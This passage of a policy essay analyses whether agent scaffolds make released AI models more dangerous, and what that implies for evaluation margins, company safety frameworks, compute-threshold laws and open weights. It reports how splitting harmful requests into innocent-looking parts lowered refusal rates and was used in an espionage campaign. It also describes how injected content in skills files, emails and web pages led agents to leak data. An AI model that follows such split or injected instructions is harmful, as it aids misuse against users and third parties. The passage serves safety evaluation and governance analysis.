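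The result most relevant to catastrophic misuse is that the share of unsafe requests Llama 4 refused fell from 94.4% to 83.2% under map-reduce. A call that contains only part of a request may include nothing to show that the whole is harmful. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign exploited this weakness by dividing their attacks into innocent-looking jobs for Claude. Gringras did not test dangerous abilities, though, so the size of the effect for requests about weapons is unclear.

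*CLAWSAFETY* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that could do more damage. In each of 120 cases, an agent worked through a long office task in a sandbox and came across malicious content in a skills file, an email or a web page. An attack counted as successful if the agent fully carried out the harmful action, such as leaking confidential data. Under the OpenClaw scaffold, attacks succeeded in 40.0% of cases against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75.0% against GPT-5.1, with three other models in between.

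Wei and colleagues tried other scaffolds only with Sonnet 4.6. The success rate was 45.8% under NemoClaw, which adds network and file restrictions to OpenClaw, and 48.6% under Nanobot, a lightweight alternative. The most effective attack route also changed with the scaffold, from skills files under OpenClaw to emails under Nanobot.

The conclusion that safety depends on the combination of model and scaffold is plausible, but a range of 8.6 points on one model is weak evidence for it and could be due to chance. The other two scaffolds may also have faced fewer cases. Email attacks succeeded 58.3% of the time under NemoClaw, which matches 14 successes in 24 cases, but no whole number of successes in the benchmark's 40 email cases gives that percentage.

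Neither experiment shows that a scaffold consistently makes a model's choices worse. But a scaffold lets a model act on a bad choice, since a model without tools can't email a file. In ClawsBench, agents took more unsafe actions once they had the instructions they needed to do the work.

### Testing a model whose scaffolds will improve

If people keep improving scaffolds after a model's release, a test before release gives a lower bound on what the model can do. In its guidelines for capability elicitation, METR proposes a way to estimate what the model could do with a moderate amount of extra work, without doing all of that work.

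The evaluator starts with some basic fine-tuning and the best available scaffold, which should at least let the model reason in writing, run commands and manage a long history. The evaluator improves this system on practice tasks and then runs it on separate test tasks. After that, somebody reads the failed runs and sorts the failures:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The model may have refused on ethical grounds, or a bug may have cut off its instructions. The evaluator fixes the problem or counts the run as a success.
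- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for the task at hand that could cause trouble elsewhere. For instance, an agent might check its work so carefully that it runs out of tokens. The evaluator can treat these as spurious, or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept the failures that remain.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. If work on the practice tasks doesn't help, they count as failures.

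Suppose a model passes 20 of 50 test tasks, and of its 30 failures, 5 are spurious, 10 are tradeoffs and 15 are real. Counting the spurious failures as successes raises its score from 40% to 50%. Counting the tradeoffs too raises it to 70%.

Suppose the company considers a score of 80% dangerous and thinks better scaffolds could add 15 points before the next test. Those 15 points are the *safety margin*, so the company should act if the model scores 65% or more. The model is below that threshold at 50% and above it at 70%. METR's guidelines allow either way of handling the tradeoffs, so two careful evaluators could reach opposite conclusions from the same runs.

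METR gives no figure for the margin, but it asks evaluators to declare that the margin is sufficient and that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. Ideally, another team would later try to beat the evaluators' result. METR had not carried out a full evaluation this way when it wrote the guidelines, and it describes them as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

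The right margin also depends on the task. A 15-point margin would cover most of the differences between complete coding scaffolds, but the extra tokens in AISI's tests made the time horizon on cyber tasks seven times as long. If the danger threshold were the ability to do 40-hour tasks, a sevenfold margin would require a company to act when its model could do tasks of about 6 hours.

Whether a failure counts as real or spurious can also change over time. METR listed trouble compressing the history of a long task as a real failure, but for a later model trained with compaction, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, fixing it may only require changing settings.

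### What the companies commit to

Anthropic has found it difficult to set safety margins. Its first safety policy called for a margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in effective training compute. In October 2024 the company reported that evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, and that existing techniques could not predict one with confidence.

Some of Anthropic's evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation, such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several answers. The company thought it unlikely that it had seriously underestimated its models. It lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed elicitation. That should produce better tests, but it also leaves more time for scaffolds to improve between them.

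The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models. This suits the scaffolding thesis fairly well, because the company reassesses old models even if their weights haven't changed. But the main text sets no standard for elicitation, so the policy doesn't guarantee that anyone will retest an old model with the newest scaffolds. Between reports, the policy calls for extra analysis only when a new model is significantly more capable or risky than those already covered.

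Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind aims to test models with suitable scaffolding and computing power, so that it can assess the systems people are likely to build with them. It also sets alert thresholds meant to warn it before a model reaches a danger level, and it may test more often if fast progress makes the gap between the threshold and that level too small.

Google DeepMind's rule for repeating a full assessment is closer to the training thesis, because the company looks for meaningful new capabilities in later versions of a model. An outsider's scaffold doesn't create a new version, so Google DeepMind would have to notice the improvement through its monitoring after release. The original framework had a similar limitation, because the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

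Google DeepMind accepts that outsiders may put much more effort than its own evaluators into eliciting most dangerous abilities, but it makes an exception for automating AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to try harder at that than a frontier AI company, so it may judge this ability partly by how much its models speed up its own work. This is reasonable if progress takes a large company's resources, but less safe if a small group could find an unusually good scaffold by luck.

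The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The framework also applies to agents that substantially advance the frontier of capability, including important ones that OpenAI uses only internally. A new scaffold built by OpenAI can therefore require an assessment even if the underlying model is old.

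OpenAI's danger thresholds also take tools into account. OpenAI judged in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity because of what it could do "with the right tools and access". OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

### Compute thresholds

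The main laws on frontier AI start from training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer.

If catastrophic risk depends on training more capable models, a limit based on training compute is a sensible place for regulation to start, because a regulator can find out about a training run before the dangerous model exists. Regulators would still have to lower the threshold as better training methods let developers get the same ability from less compute.

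If the scaffolding thesis is right, the threshold is much less reliable. Suppose a model needs 10²⁶ training operations to be dangerous without a scaffold, and a cheap scaffold improves a model as much as a tenfold increase in training compute. (Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of at least that size for one scaffold on one coding test.) A model trained with 10²⁵ operations would then be dangerous with the scaffold, but California's law would not cover it. Better scaffolds would not increase its training compute, so it would never cross the threshold.

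Lowering the threshold by a factor of ten would catch this model, but it would also cover many more developers. The gain from scaffolds varies so much between tasks that any single correction would be too large for some dangers and too small for others. A training-compute threshold is better used to decide which models need testing. The test results, with a margin for gains from later scaffolds, can then determine what the developer has to do.

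### Open weights and retesting

The margin should be larger for a model whose weights are public. Suppose better scaffolds double the time horizon of a fixed model every year. A company that hosts the model and retests it every six months needs a margin of about 1.4 (the square root of 2), because it can restrict access if the next test goes badly. If the weights are public and people keep using them for three years, the margin has to be 2³, or 8.

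The difference shrinks if scaffolds add little, as the training thesis implies, but it doesn't disappear, because outsiders can also fine-tune open weights. Tests before an open release therefore have to include fine-tuning under either thesis. Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to release the weights of a model that has reached a danger level if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. If the scaffolding thesis is right, the company has to consider scaffolds that don't exist yet when it makes that judgement.

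For hosted models, when to retest also depends on which thesis is right. If danger comes from training, a company should test each new version of the weights, including updates sold under the same name. If it can come from scaffolds, the company should also retest old versions on a schedule, and sooner if somebody publishes a scaffold that performs much better than the one used in its tests. The CSIS guide recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require regular evaluations, plus a reassessment after any material change in performance. That wording would cover improvements from scaffolds as well as from training.

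### Guarding scaffolds

Companies already try to protect model weights from theft. If the scaffolding thesis is right, a very good scaffold might also be worth protecting, especially if it works with open models. But a scaffold is much harder to keep secret than weights, because it may be only a few hundred lines of code, and someone who hears how it works can write another. Christiano noted that people discovered chain of thought independently several times within two months of GPT-3's release.

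Secrecy would also make testing harder. Christiano wanted evaluators to share what they knew about agents, including design details that they couldn't easily separate from the results. He thought the greatest danger over the next few years was that AI would take people by surprise. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing information about capabilities were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from speeding up AI. That estimate covered general information about what models can and can't do, not a working scaffold for attacking power grids. Evaluators could report how well such a scaffold performed without publishing its code.

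### What European and Californian rules require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign the part on systemic risk agree to test their models with state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include scaffolds, tools and extra computing. The tests have to match what the relevant attackers could do and how people are expected to use the model.

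The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after the assessment. A company has to update its report on a model if the model's capabilities change materially, for instance because it gets new tools or more computing power at the time of use. It also has to update the report if people start integrating the model into other systems in materially different ways. For its most capable models, a company normally has to update the report at least every six months. A framework hosted by METR (2025) has similar terms and sets points for lighter and fuller evaluations during development and deployment.

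The Code therefore covers most of what companies that train models would need to do if the scaffolding thesis is correct. Its weakness is that each company sets the size of the margin itself, and nobody yet has a reliable way to calculate it.

California's law requires less. Large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The law does not specify how hard they must try to elicit a model's abilities. An outsider's scaffold is unlikely to count as a modified version, so it probably wouldn't trigger a new report. The law's security provision protects unreleased weights, not scaffolds.

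In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices fit both sets of rules. The laws grew partly out of company policies like Anthropic's, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. If companies omit outside scaffolds from their policies, lawmakers who copy those policies are likely to omit them too.

### Who should have the duties?

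Even if scaffolds can be dangerous, regulating them directly would be difficult because millions of people build software that calls AI models. A licence requirement for agent loops would apply to a student's homework and a shop's customer service bot, and criminals would ignore it. Regulators often couldn't tell a scaffold's purpose from its code, since a scanner that finds flaws for an attacker can find the same flaws for the software's owner.

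The usual reply is that the duties can stay with model developers even if part of the danger comes from scaffolds. A developer can test its model in strong scaffolds, leave a safety margin, watch for misuse and retest. Few companies develop such models, and they have the money and expertise to do this. The European Commission's guidelines already work roughly this way. Someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes responsible for it as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, so writing a scaffold, which uses no training compute, normally doesn't make someone a provider. Anthropic's policy likewise recommends sparing smaller AI developers unnecessary work.

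This reply is mostly convincing for hosted models. But a scaffold can send different parts of a job to models from different companies, so that no company sees enough of the job to recognise an attack. The developer of an open model can still test it before release but has little control over it afterwards.

Companies that rent out computing and run open models for customers could fill some of this gap. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) proposed that governments require these "inference providers", along with model developers, businesses that deploy AI, and users, to secure the systems they control. Including every user brings back the problem of regulating millions of people. Inference providers are a more practical target, because there are fewer of them and an attack that needs thousands of long runs would probably have to use a data centre. They would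 not see a small model running on a home computer, so the main point of control there is still the developer's decision to release the weights.
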